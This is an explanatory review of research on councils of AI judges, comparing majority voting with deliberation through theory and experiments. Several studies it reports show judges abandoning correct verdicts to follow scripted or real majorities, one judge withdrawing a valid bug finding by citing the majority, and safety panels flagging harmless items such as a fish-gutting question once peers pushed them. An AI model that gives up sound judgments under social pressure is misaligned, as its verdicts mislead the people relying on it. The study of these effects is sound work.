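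This requires the average belief of the agents that an agent reads, itself included, to equal its own belief. Copies of one model that all read one another satisfy the condition. Different models generally don't, but their pooled belief can still be a martingale. Suppose two agents with total counts of 10 have beliefs of 0.9 and 0.3 in the correct answer, and each adds both agents' answers to its counts. Their expected beliefs after one round are 0.85 and 0.35, so the expected average stays at 0.6.

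Voting, by contrast, magnifies a small advantage for the right answer. Choi and colleagues prove a version of the Condorcet theorem for questions with several options. Voting helps when independent agents are more likely to give the right answer than any other, even if each gives it less than half the time.

Discussion can slightly weaken the vote in this model. If three agents each start with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. After one round in which each agent adds all three answers to its counts, their average belief in the right answer is still 0.6, but the majority is right only 64.2% of the time. The agents have all shifted in the same direction, so their votes cancel fewer errors.

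### How copies of one model did in practice

Choi and colleagues tested these predictions mostly on question answering rather than grading. Five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B, answered questions from seven datasets. The researchers compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds in which every copy read all the others' answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

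| Task | Qwen, vote | Qwen, after discussion | Llama, vote | Llama, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| School mathematics | 94.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Medicine | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Sentence completion | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| Common sense | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| Choosing the better response | 48.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
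| Average | 76.9 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

Voting won by about three points on average with both models. For Qwen, the whole lead came from arithmetic; on the other six tasks, the two methods averaged 73.2% and 73.4%. Each dataset had only 100 to 300 questions, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. The last task, picking the more helpful or harmless of two responses, is the closest to an LLM judge's work, but both methods scored near chance on it, so the result is little help in evaluating councils.

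Further rounds didn't help. After five rounds, the averages were 70.5% for Qwen and 67.6% for Llama. With three GPT-4 agents, voting and discussion differed by at most 1.6 points on all four datasets tested.

The method used to extract answers can determine whether voting or discussion scores higher. On school mathematics, voting beat discussion when the researchers made every copy of the model state its final answer in a fixed format. With the looser extraction method from an earlier study, discussion scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%.

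The researchers also plotted the copies' average accuracy by round. Most of the lines are nearly flat, as a martingale predicts, but Qwen's average on formal logic fell from 49% to 40% between rounds 1 and 5. The lines also start at round 1, when Qwen's copies averaged 54% on arithmetic, compared with 81% for single copies working alone. If round 1 is the first exchange, as the paper's numbering suggests, that exchange lowered average accuracy by 27 points, which a martingale does not predict. Between rounds 2 and 3, the average on arithmetic stayed at 48.8% while the majority's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%.

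In another version, an agent that had given the right answer kept it for the rest of the discussion. This sets the loss rate to zero, and after five rounds Qwen's average was 83%, compared with 71% in ordinary discussion. However, this method requires knowing the answers in advance. A practical substitute let agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. It raised the two-round average by about three points, to 76.3%, just below the 76.9% of a simple vote.

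### Why the two proofs are compatible

In the model of Choi and colleagues, a peer's message is a bare answer that adds one to a count, whether it is right or wrong. The message comes from the same belief the listener already holds, so on average it carries no information about the truth. In the model of Hu and colleagues, a message's weight depends on its content, so C's objection can outweigh a vague statement that the years look correct.

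A small change to the counting example turns one result into the other. Suppose the agent with counts of 3 and 2 can check its peer's reasons, and so adds two for a right answer and only one for a wrong one. Its expected belief is now

$$0.6\times\frac{5}{7} + 0.4\times\frac{3}{6} \approx 0.63$$

Discussion helps because correct answers get more weight. If wrong answers count double instead, because the reasons for them are more persuasive, expected belief falls to 0.57.

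Other researchers have added such an asymmetry to the counting model. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights each answer by the agent's confidence, which makes belief in the right answer drift upward if confident agents are more often right. It also starts the discussion from more diverse answers, which raises the initial chance of success but leaves the later rounds neutral. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), each agent privately criticises the discussion, and training is meant to bring those criticisms closer to the truth.

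Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, also consider the two proofs compatible. They propose that a lead model answer alone unless its confidence is low, in which case it consults a peer. Their theorem guarantees a gain if a peer's correct reasoning raises the lead model's accuracy by some fixed amount and consulting does no harm when the peer has no correct reasoning to offer. This assumes a high correction rate and a low loss rate, and an experiment would have to show that both hold.

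The flat results of Choi and colleagues are relevant to councils that exchange reasons, because only their theory leaves reasons out. In the experiments, the agents read one another's full responses and still gained little, so these small models apparently made poor use of the reasons. Newer models may make better use of them. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B stayed close to the martingale prediction, while the newer Qwen3-4B kept a lead over voting from round to round.

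### What both methods lose

*Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) compares voting and discussion with an ideal decision-maker who sees every agent's private evidence. It uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. According to the theorem, if one source of information can be produced from another by dropping details or adding noise, nobody can make better decisions on average with the copy than with the original.

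A vote is a blurred copy in this sense because it reduces each judge's evidence to a single verdict. Suppose one judge has strong evidence against an answer and gives it a 90% chance of being wrong, while two others have weak evidence and each give it a 60% chance of being right. The answer passes by two votes to one. If the three pieces of evidence are independent and the answer was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, multiplying the probabilities gives $0.9\times0.4\times0.4 = 0.144$ for wrong and $0.1\times0.6\times0.6 = 0.036$ for right. The answer therefore has an 80% chance of being wrong.

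Discussion also depends on what the agents know, so its result can't be more informative than their pooled evidence. A council that shared and weighed all its evidence perfectly would reach this limit, but it falls short whenever a judge leaves out something it noticed or the others give that evidence the wrong weight. The theorem sets the same limit for voting and discussion and doesn't determine which comes closer to it.

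Zhang and colleagues tried to approach the ceiling without discussion. They sampled five answers from each of five models, estimated each model's probability for every option and multiplied the estimates. They used a few hundred labelled questions to calibrate the estimates. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from this method, a majority vote and two rounds of discussion.

| Task | Majority vote | Discussion | Multiplied probabilities |
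|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 84.9 | 86.0 | 87.9 |
| Formal logic | 61.9 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Sentence completion | 80.3 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Common sense | 85.3 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| Choosing the better response | 56.3 | 58.7 | 59.0 |
| Medical entrance exams | 61.7 | 62.0 | 64.7 |

When the models differed from each other, discussion beat the vote on five of the six tasks, which it failed to do in most of the tests with copies of one model. But the large gain on formal logic may come mostly from the extra answers that discussion produces. A vote over five samples from every model scored 70.8% on that task, slightly more than discussion.

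Multiplying probabilities also counts shared evidence more than once. If two judges each assign an answer 80% probability for the same reason, the combined probability is 94%, even though the second judge adds no new evidence. Because the errors of LLM judges are strongly correlated, the method tends to produce overconfident estimates.

Blackwell's framework also leaves out what may be the main benefit of a council, which is that judges can point out things that others have overlooked. The framework assumes that agents draw every conclusion their evidence supports. A judge like that would gain nothing from C's objection, because it already has the list of years and can divide 1900 by 400. Real judges do overlook such things, but neither the ceiling nor the counting model includes this benefit.

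## How judges mislead one another

Reading what other judges wrote can show a judge something it overlooked, but it can also lead the judge to give up a correct verdict. According to the conformity objection, judges often change their verdicts because most of the others disagree, another judge sounds certain, or they tend to trust the source, regardless of how good the reasons are. To the extent that this happens, discussion spreads the view that had the most support at the start, whether or not it is correct.

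### Learning from peers and yielding to them

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often go along with a group that is plainly wrong. In his experiment, as described in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), a participant sat with seven to nine actors, and everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The actors spoke first, and on some trials they all named a wrong line. Participants went along with them on about 32% of these trials. When one actor gave the right answer, the rate dropped to about 5.5%.

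The actors in Asch's conformity experiments gave no reasons, so only their answers could sway the participant. A judge in a council can also read its peers' reasons, so it may change its verdict because it learned from those reasons or because it yielded to its peers. To find out which, a researcher can remove the reasons and see whether the judge still changes its verdict.

Following a majority is sometimes sensible. Suppose a judge that is right on 68% of pass-or-fail items disagrees with six equally accurate peers. If all seven err independently, the odds that the six are right are $(0.68/0.32)^{6-1}$, or about 43 to 1, and the judge should defer even without hearing their reasons. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that judges share many errors before any exchange. If the six peers carry only as much information as two independent ones, the odds fall to roughly 2 to 1, and a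 judge that has found a specific flaw has good reason to keep its verdict.

### Six peers who are all wrong

In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested how AI judges of content safety respond to a wrong majority. Six open-weight models, one with 32 billion parameters and five with 7 to 9 billion, labelled items from six safety datasets as safe or unsafe. Each model judged each item alone, then again after a message in which six simulated peers all gave the wrong label. In a control condition, the six peers abstained.

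One item asked for the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when they judged alone. After they saw six peers choose "unsafe" in short lines such as "My current choice is A", all six called it unsafe.

The table shows how often the models wrongly flagged harmless items. The panel flagged an item if at least four of its six members did.

| Condition | Average judge | Panel of six |
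|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers give the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% |

False alarms rose by 20 percentage points when the models judged again alongside peers who had expressed no opinion, so Hu and Qu measured the effect of the wrong label against that condition. Voting reduced false alarms in the first two conditions and increased them in the third. After the wrong message, several models flagged almost every harmless item, so there were always four votes to flag and the panel's false-alarm rate was 100%. Hu and Qu calculated that the panel would also reach 100% if its members erred independently at their new individual rates. The harm came from each judge's higher error rate, which voting then magnified, as the Condorcet theorem predicts for judges that are usually wrong.

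When peers contradicted a judge's verdict, the judge switched from "safe" to "unsafe" about 75% of the time, but from "unsafe" to "safe" only about 17% of the time. The two figures come from different mixes of items and models, so they don't describe a tendency that every model shares. They do help explain why the panel's miss rate for harmful items rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%.

Some models abandoned correct verdicts when a single reviewer, presented as senior, called harmful items safe. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 99% of its correct verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 76%. Two other models abandoned about a third of theirs, and the last two abandoned none.

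Judges switched to "unsafe" on 86% of the harmless items they had rated 0 out of 10 for harm, compared with 65% of those they had rated higher, so doubtful items don't explain the false alarms.

The experiment tests only one part of deliberation, exposure to other judges' verdicts. Hu and Qu scripted the peers, who gave no reasons, and in the main condition all six gave the wrong label. Real judges are often right and often disagree. The 100% figure is the panel's error rate after every member has read the same false verdict, so it doesn't estimate how often a real council would be wrong.

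The main models were also small, and larger commercial models varied widely. On three datasets, with about 40 harmless items in each, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to "unsafe" on every item it had first called safe. The rate was 78–95% for GPT-4o mini, 8–20% for GPT-4.1 mini and 12–58% for GPT-5.4 mini.

### What moves a judge in a real exchange

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had a council of seven models from seven companies judge whether 600 programs were correct. Each model then saw the other six verdicts, without names and with up to 400 characters of reasons for each, and judged again. Excluding ties, 96.3% of the changed verdicts moved toward the majority the judge had seen. One judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection, writing, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

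That judge clearly yielded to the vote count, but the 96.3% figure is weaker evidence of this. The first majority was right on 92% of these programs, so a judge that reread the code and corrected its own mistake would usually have moved toward the majority too.

Shu therefore ran the second round again, giving the judges less information. On 280 programs, the judges were unanimous 43% of the time at first and 84% of the time after a second look with no information about their peers. Seeing the peers' verdicts raised this to about 90%, and seeing their reasons as well raised it to 94%. Most of the convergence came from looking again, and the reasons added only 4.3 percentage points.

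In another control, Shu showed the judges random verdicts. When judges then changed their own verdicts, 89.5% of the changes matched the random majority. This is weak evidence that the majority swayed them. Each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so about 99% of the majorities favored "correct". Most of the programs were also correct, so judges could have switched to "correct" for that reason instead.

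The controls also leave out many of the hardest cases. Shu dropped a program whenever any judge's reply was unreadable, which removed 277 of the 600 programs in the first exchange. The judges had been much more divided on those programs, and reasons might have mattered more there.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced good and bad changes of answer separately. Five copies of GPT-4o were given multiple-choice questions on which they had disagreed. Starting from the same first answer, each copy reconsidered under three conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasons. The table counts each change under the condition with the least information that produced it.

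| What it took to change the answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second look alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing the peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasons as well | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The copies changed 37% of their answers with no peers. When a copy changed its answer only after reading reasons, it was slightly more likely to go from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

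These counts partly reflect a lack of correct answers to adopt. About half of the wrong answers that remained after a second look belonged to copies with no correct peer. Hao and colleagues therefore also calculated a correction rate for copies with at least one correct peer, and adjusted for how many peers shared each copy's first answer. When copies saw only their peers' answers, the correction rate was 33% and the loss rate 24%. When they also saw the reasons, the rates were 40% and 32%. The copies did learn something from their peers, but reading reasons made good and bad changes more common by about the same amount.

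The number of peers who gave an answer strongly influenced a copy's own answer. When the researchers controlled the mix of answers that a copy saw, its accuracy was 14% with one correct peer out of four, 61% with two and 89% with three. This influence is a serious problem for a council, whose main advantage over a vote is that a lone judge with a sound objection can prevail.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) adds evidence from inside the models. It uses two-step questions. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must first identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. Three scripted peers then give a wrong answer, such as Rome. As the model begins its second answer, the researchers examine its internal activity for traces of the unstated fact.

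In three of four open-weight models, agents that had given in to the majority still represented the fact that supported their original answer. This fact appeared more often than an unrelated one among the 100 words that the researchers' method read most strongly. The gaps were 85, 22 and 24 percentage points, but only 3 points in the fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B. Representing this fact doesn't prove that the agents privately believed their first answer, because they also represented the fact behind their peers' answer.

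In Ni and Zou's experiment, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own first answer and on 89% when that answer was hidden. A council should probably keep each judge's first verdict, and the reasons for it, in that judge's prompt during the discussion, although this result comes from factual questions and one small model.

### Familiar sources and hidden names

Soffer and colleagues tested whether models yield more to peers labelled as members of their own group. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, then showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong one. The labels divided the participants into AI systems and humans, into model families, or into arbitrary groups called Blue and Green. Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The table shows the rates with labels, averaged over the three kinds of group,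 and the effect of adding a peer who gave the right answer.

| Who gave the wrong answer | No dissenter | Dissenter from the model's own group | Dissenter from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The models yielded slightly more to their own group, but for model families alone the increase was not statistically significant. They discounted the other group more strongly, even when the groups were only colors. Asch's participants became far more independent when one person disagreed with the majority, but the models did not. A correct dissenter from the other group made them more likely to follow their own group's mistake.

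Most of this effect disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. The rate without labels fell to 6.7%, and on average the rates with own-group and other-group majorities no longer differed significantly from it. Soffer and colleagues did not test grading, but judges on a council normally write reasons, so they may be less exposed to this effect than judges that return only a verdict.

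Hiding names is the obvious remedy, and Choi and colleagues found that it prevents more bad changes than good ones. With Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, removing the "self" and "peer" labels made agents 64% less likely to give up a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 15% less likely to adopt a peer's right answer. The ratio of good changes to bad ones therefore more than doubled.

These agents were not grading. Also, a judge can still count votes when names are hidden. The judge in Shu's council that deferred to "the majority of reviewers" didn't know who any of them were.

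### Biases that grow after discussion

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether discussion reduces the biases that judges already have. A judge model compared two answers, a critic responded, and the judge could then revise its verdict. This continued for three rounds. Only the judge's verdict counted, so the arrangement falls between a council and a judge with an adviser.

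The researchers ran every comparison twice, making one change to the prompt between runs that should not have affected the verdict. They swapped the order of the answers, padded one of them, claimed that most people preferred one, or told the judge to reason through the task first. They measured how often the verdict stayed the same.

Verdicts became less consistent after the first round on all four tests and with every pairing of judge and critic. Two more rounds did not restore the lost consistency. When DeepSeek-V3 judged with a copy of itself as critic, 82% of its first verdicts stayed the same when the answers switched order. That fell to 72% after one round and was still 72% after three.

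Ma and colleagues interpret this as increased bias, but their measure can't separate bias from instability. Two discussions of the same answers can end in different verdicts by chance, and the measure counts any such difference as bias. Lower consistency is a fault in a judge either way, but it doesn't show how many verdicts were wrong.

A meta-judge, or chair, was less affected by these biases than open discussion was. Its consistency was usually within 2 percentage points of a single judge's. When the order of the answers changed, a meta-judge that read verdicts from more judges could be more consistent than a single judge. On one dataset, GPT-4o mini's consistency rose from 79% when it judged alone to 85% when it was a meta-judge with verdicts from four models. A developer who mainly wants to limit these biases therefore has some reason to prefer a chair to open discussion.

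The study also bears on a common remedy for conformity, appointing a dissenter. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, but the judge's consistency still fell. It rose when the researchers used a critic they had modified so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o mini kept 83% of its verdicts when the order changed, compared with 79% alone and 65% with a copy of itself as critic. A dissenter seems to help when it lacks the judge's bias. Instructing models to disagree can do harm, as it did to some groups on HiddenBench.

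### How often judges give way when challenged

A judge may also give up its verdict just because someone questions it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested this with nine frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The models did 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a text was toxic or whether an AI had written it. A challenger then disputed each verdict, for ten turns in most tests. Sometimes the challenger expressed mild doubt, and sometimes it claimed expertise or said that other reviewers disagreed.

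In the paper's headline result, judges flipped 25–71% of their verdicts under scripted challenges. These figures are the lowest and highest averages for any two-way task, taken across all nine judges, when the challenger claimed that other reviewers disagreed. When another model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies, the averages were 62–91%. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt altered only 2–9% of verdicts, so chance variation explains little of the flipping.

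When judges changed their verdicts under the scripted challenges, 56–63% of the changes moved away from the reference label. A judge that is right on 60% of items and flips at random would also make 60% of its flips in the wrong direction, so the result suggests that the judges barely distinguished mistaken challenges from justified ones. It doesn't show that they give way more readily when they are right.

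These rates are higher than a council should expect, because the researchers chose borderline items and the challenger always took the opposite side, whereas another judge would often agree. On an unfiltered sample from one dataset, judges flipped 5 to 13 percentage points less often under scripted challenges. But councils tend to deliberate on the items where judges are most likely to flip. In the Meta study, the nine judges flipped more often on items where their first verdicts were more evenly split.

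A developer can respond by testing judges before choosing them. Grok-4.1 Reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts and GPT-5 kept 42%, averaged over every task and type of challenge. Shu found a similar spread on a code-judging council, where judges changed between 0.7% and 26.1% of their verdicts after one exchange. The ranking of the judges was almost the same when their peers' verdicts were random. Steadiness alone is a poor criterion, though, because a judge that never changes its verdict can't correct a mistake. The test should measure the correction rate and the loss rate on items like those the council will grade.

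### Remedies for following the majority

The simplest remedy is to tell judges to think for themselves. When Hu and Qu tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, it restored 44% of the verdicts that the wrong message had changed. A prompt telling the model to be vigilant restored 19%, but which prompt worked better varied between datasets. Hao and colleagues gave a similar instruction to the 20% of their copies that were most likely to adopt a peer's answer. The instruction doesn't indicate which peers are right, and the copies made fewer helpful changes as well as fewer harmful ones, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

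Hiding the vote count might work better. A council could show each distinct argument once, without revealing how many judges made it. In Hu and Qu's experiment, one wrong peer raised the rate at which judges switched to "unsafe" by about 12 percentage points, and with six wrong peers the rate reached 96%. None of these studies tested hiding the count on grading.

They also didn't test whether judges do better when they read reasons before verdicts. This order could encourage judges to check an objection before they know how popular it is. But withholding verdicts wouldn't protect judges from bad reasons, which Hao and colleagues found can mislead more than bare answers do. On questions where GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, it adopted a single peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer gave no reasons and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but mistaken argument. The rate rose from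 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus.

A council could also require judges to cite specific grounds for every changed verdict, such as a line of code or a clause in the rubric. This rule would have blocked the change by the judge that cited only the majority's opinion, but not a change based on an imaginary bug. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* found that wrong rejections of code cite specific claims as often as wrong approvals do. The judges would still have to check the cited grounds, by running the code if possible. No experiment described here isolates the effect of this rule on grading. Shu's design could isolate it if only half the judges had to cite the program before changing a verdict.

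## Experiments that compare voting with deliberation

Only an experiment can show whether discussion makes a given set of judges more or less accurate. The cleanest design compares the same judges' votes before and after they talk.

Some of the evidence for councils comes from comparing them with a single judge instead of an independent panel. Yu reports that ChatEval's correlation with human judgments was roughly 10–16% higher than a single judge's. But panels often beat a single judge too, so ChatEval's judges might have achieved some or all of that gain by voting without discussion.

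### Seven copies of one model

Hu and colleagues, who devised the Beta-Binomial stopping rule, compared voting with discussion on six datasets. In the voting condition, seven copies of a model judged each item and the majority decided. In the discussion condition, the copies also read one another's responses and judged again, repeating this until all seven agreed or ten rounds had passed. If they still disagreed, the majority decided.

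In LLMBar and JudgeBench, judges pick the better of two responses. They pick the one true answer among three in the TruthfulQA items, and decide whether a statement about sports is plausible in the BIG-Bench items. In MLLM-Judge and JudgeAnything, they compare responses to questions about images. The table shows how many percentage points discussion added to or subtracted from the accuracy of the vote.

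| Dataset | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | +4.1 | +1.0 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| JudgeBench | +1.9 | +2.1 | +0.2 | −1.9 |
| TruthfulQA | +2.3 | +1.5 | −3.9 | +1.4 |
| BIG-Bench (sports) | +0.8 | +0.3 | −4.4 | −7.8 |
| MLLM-Judge | +1.3 | +1.1 | −0.5 | not tested |
| JudgeAnything | +2.3 | 0.0 | −0.8 | not tested |

Discussion did better in 15 of the 22 comparisons, but the average gain was only 0.3 points because the losses were larger. Gemini's accuracy rose from 77.75% (±2.35) to 81.83% (±2.18) on LLMBar and from 66.13% (±3.72) to 68.06% (±3.66) on JudgeBench. Llama's accuracy on the sports statements fell from 81.80% (±2.39) to 74.00% (±2.72), below the 78.67% that a single copy scored.

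The paper labels these ranges standard errors, but their size matches 95% margins of error. If the vote and the discussion are treated as separate samples, only three of the 22 differences are too large to be explained by chance. These are Gemini's gain on LLMBar and Llama's and Qwen's losses on the sports statements. Even Gemini's gain is doubtful. Its margins are the size expected from about 1,200 judgments, but LLMBar has only 419 items, so the researchers probably counted repeated judgments of the same items. With 419 judgments, each margin would be about 4 points and the gain could be due to chance. A paired test, which uses only the items where the two methods disagree, might detect smaller differences.

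Hu and colleagues suggest that discussion helps most on hard tasks where the judges disagree at first, and adds little on easy ones. That fits the results on LLMBar, where all four models gained accuracy. It doesn't explain why Llama lost almost 8 points on the sports statements while Gemini, which started from nearly the same accuracy, gained slightly. The model seems to matter at least as much as the task. Gemini gained on every dataset, by an average of 2.1 points, while Qwen and Llama lost an average of 1.0 and 1.5 points. Model strength doesn't fully explain these differences, since Gemma, the smallest of the four, didn't lose accuracy on any dataset.

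Most of the benefit came in the early rounds. After three rounds, Gemini's accuracy on LLMBar was 81.30%, about half a percentage point below its accuracy with a limit of ten rounds.

The researchers also tried to make the discussion more varied. After each round they passed on only five of the seven responses, choosing them to include as many different verdicts as possible. Llama's accuracy on the sports statements barely changed, from 74.00% to 74.07%, and its accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 58.90% to 56.40%. Hu and colleagues point out that judging tasks usually have few possible verdicts and few lines of reasoning, which leaves little variety to choose from.

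### Panels and role-players on a consistency test

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges without reference labels. Their test suite, SAGE, checks whether a judge contradicts itself. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, one model wrote all six, so the answers are much closer in quality.

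SAGE's first measure is the share of pairs on which the verdict depends on the order. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge prefers answer $i$ when it comes first, −1 if it prefers $j$, and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge reverses the sign when the answers change places, so the inconsistency on a question with $n$ answers is

$$\mathrm{IPI} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{I}\,(y_{ij}\neq -y_{ji})$$

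where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The second measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change before they all fit a single ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders, that number is two.

Feng and colleagues built two PoLL-style panels, each with three different models that judged separately. They also ran ChatEval with three copies of one Qwen3 model playing a critic, a psychologist and a scientist. The table shows the first measure, for which lower values are better.

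| Judges | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong panel, best member alone | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Strong panel, combined verdict | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Weaker panel, best member alone | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Weaker panel, combined verdict | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B alone | 12.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-4B in three roles, after discussion | 33.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B alone | 18.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-30B in three roles, after discussion | 26.1% | 51.8% |

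Both panels contradicted themselves less than their best member did. The largest improvement was 15%, for the weaker panel on the second measure. Discussion among the role-players made the smaller model much less consistent, increasing its inconsistency by up to 162% on the second measure. The larger model became less consistent on easy pairs but more consistent on hard ones.

That one improvement depends on the baseline, because the single judges in the ChatEval comparison gave a verdict without explaining it. When a single Qwen3-30B judge explained its reasoning before giving a verdict, it contradicted itself on 41.3% of hard pairs, compared with 51.8% when three copies discussed the pairs in different roles.

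Feng and colleagues then cut the discussion to one round, let the role-players speak at the same time, and replaced the psychologist with a member of the general public. Every variant was still less consistent than the single judge.

In one transcript of a discussion that went wrong, the role-players compared two explanations of tektites, glassy stones that form when a meteorite melts rock. The critic spoke first and said there was "no scientific evidence" linking them to the Chicxulub impact, which ended the age of the dinosaurs. Geologists widely accept the link, and the answer that mentioned it was the better one. The psychologist and the scientist accepted the critic's claim at once. In the second round the critic repeated the claim, and the other two agreed with the verdict again without checking it. The claim was specific and confident, and nobody could look it up. Because the role-players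 spoke in turn, the other two had no earlier verdicts of their own to defend.

SAGE measures consistency, not accuracy, so a judge that calls every pair a tie gets a perfect score. Feng and colleagues found that, among 13 single models, the less consistent ones tended to make more errors, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89. But this doesn't show how many verdicts a discussion turns from right to wrong. Some of the inconsistency after discussion may also be due to chance, as in the test by Ma and colleagues.

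The comparison also changes both the models and the procedure, since the panels used different models without discussion and the councils used one model with discussion. To separate their effects, the researchers would also have needed a vote among the three role-players and a discussion among the three different models.

### Judges who vote or deliberate after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of council in one experiment, reported in an extended version of a paper accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2026. Their judges read a debate about a true and a false statement, and then voted or deliberated. In one case, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had only supported research into them and then given up. Each judge gave a verdict before and after the debate.

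Without assigned beliefs, model judges were usually right before the debate started. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement about 85% of the time, which left few mistakes to correct. The researchers therefore told half of the model judges to hold a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the other half to hold the true one. They told the judges to rely on this belief and the arguments, not on their general knowledge, but allowed them to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough.

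Every panel of three judges was split two to one between a true belief and a false one, and panels of seven were split four to three. Each debate went both to panels where most judges held the true belief and to panels where most held the false one, so an accuracy near 50% results from the design and doesn't indicate how often an ordinary council would be right.

Homogeneous councils consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. For diverse councils, the researchers drew judges at random from five models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) and gave each judge a different demographic profile. The judges first shared their key points, then responded to one another and gave a final verdict, all writing at the same time in each step.

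| Council | Before the debate | After the debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies that had to agree | 50.78% | 48.96% | 44.04% |
| Three copies, free to differ | 51.09% | 50.51% | 50.00% |
| Seven copies, free to differ | 50.54% | 50.94% | 48.09% |
| Diverse council of three, free to differ | 59.85% | 59.51% | 63.13% |
| Diverse council of seven, free to differ | 61.26% | 58.26% | 64.29% |

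The first row gives the accuracy of the group's decision, and the other rows give the average accuracy of individual judges.

#### When the judges had to agree

Forced consensus lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, a statistically significant drop. The entire drop came from councils in which most judges had the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.55% to 81.91%. Judges in the minority switched 53.8% of the time when they had to agree, compared with 25.1% when they were free to differ.

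That pressure alone should have protected correct majorities, because a dissenter who gives in doesn't change the majority's verdict. The scoring may be part of the explanation, since the researchers counted a council as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in 4.1% of cases. If all of those councils had begun with a correct majority, this rule would account for 4.1 of the 4.9 points. A developer would more likely fall back on a vote in such cases, so the experiment probably overstates the harm.

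Carro and colleagues also ran separate panels of three copies that only voted. These panels were right 53.79% of the time, or 55.30% when votes were weighted by the judges' confidence. Both results are clearly better than the 44.04% from forced consensus, but deliberation can't explain the whole gap. After the debate and before any deliberation, the majority was right 53.79% of the time in the voting panels and only 48.96% of the time in the consensus councils. Both used three copies of the same model that had read the same debates, but the voting judges were prompted to vote and the council judges to prepare for a deliberation. About half of the final 9.75-point gap existed before deliberation. Comparing the same councils before and after deliberation is a better way to measure its effect.

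#### When the judges were different models

Deliberation raised the average accuracy of diverse seven-judge councils from 58.26% to 64.29%, and the gain was statistically clear. The accuracy of homogeneous seven-judge councils fell from 50.94% to 48.09%, but that drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two changes in accuracy was also statistically clear. Councils of three judges showed a similar but weaker pattern. Deliberation improved the accuracy of diverse seven-judge councils even when four of the seven judges held the false belief, from 53.32% to 56.85%.

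The researchers also counted how often judges in the minority changed their verdicts.

| Council, free to differ | True-belief judges in the minority who gave up the right verdict | False-belief judges in the minority who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Diverse council of three | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Diverse council of seven | 11.1% | 27.8% |

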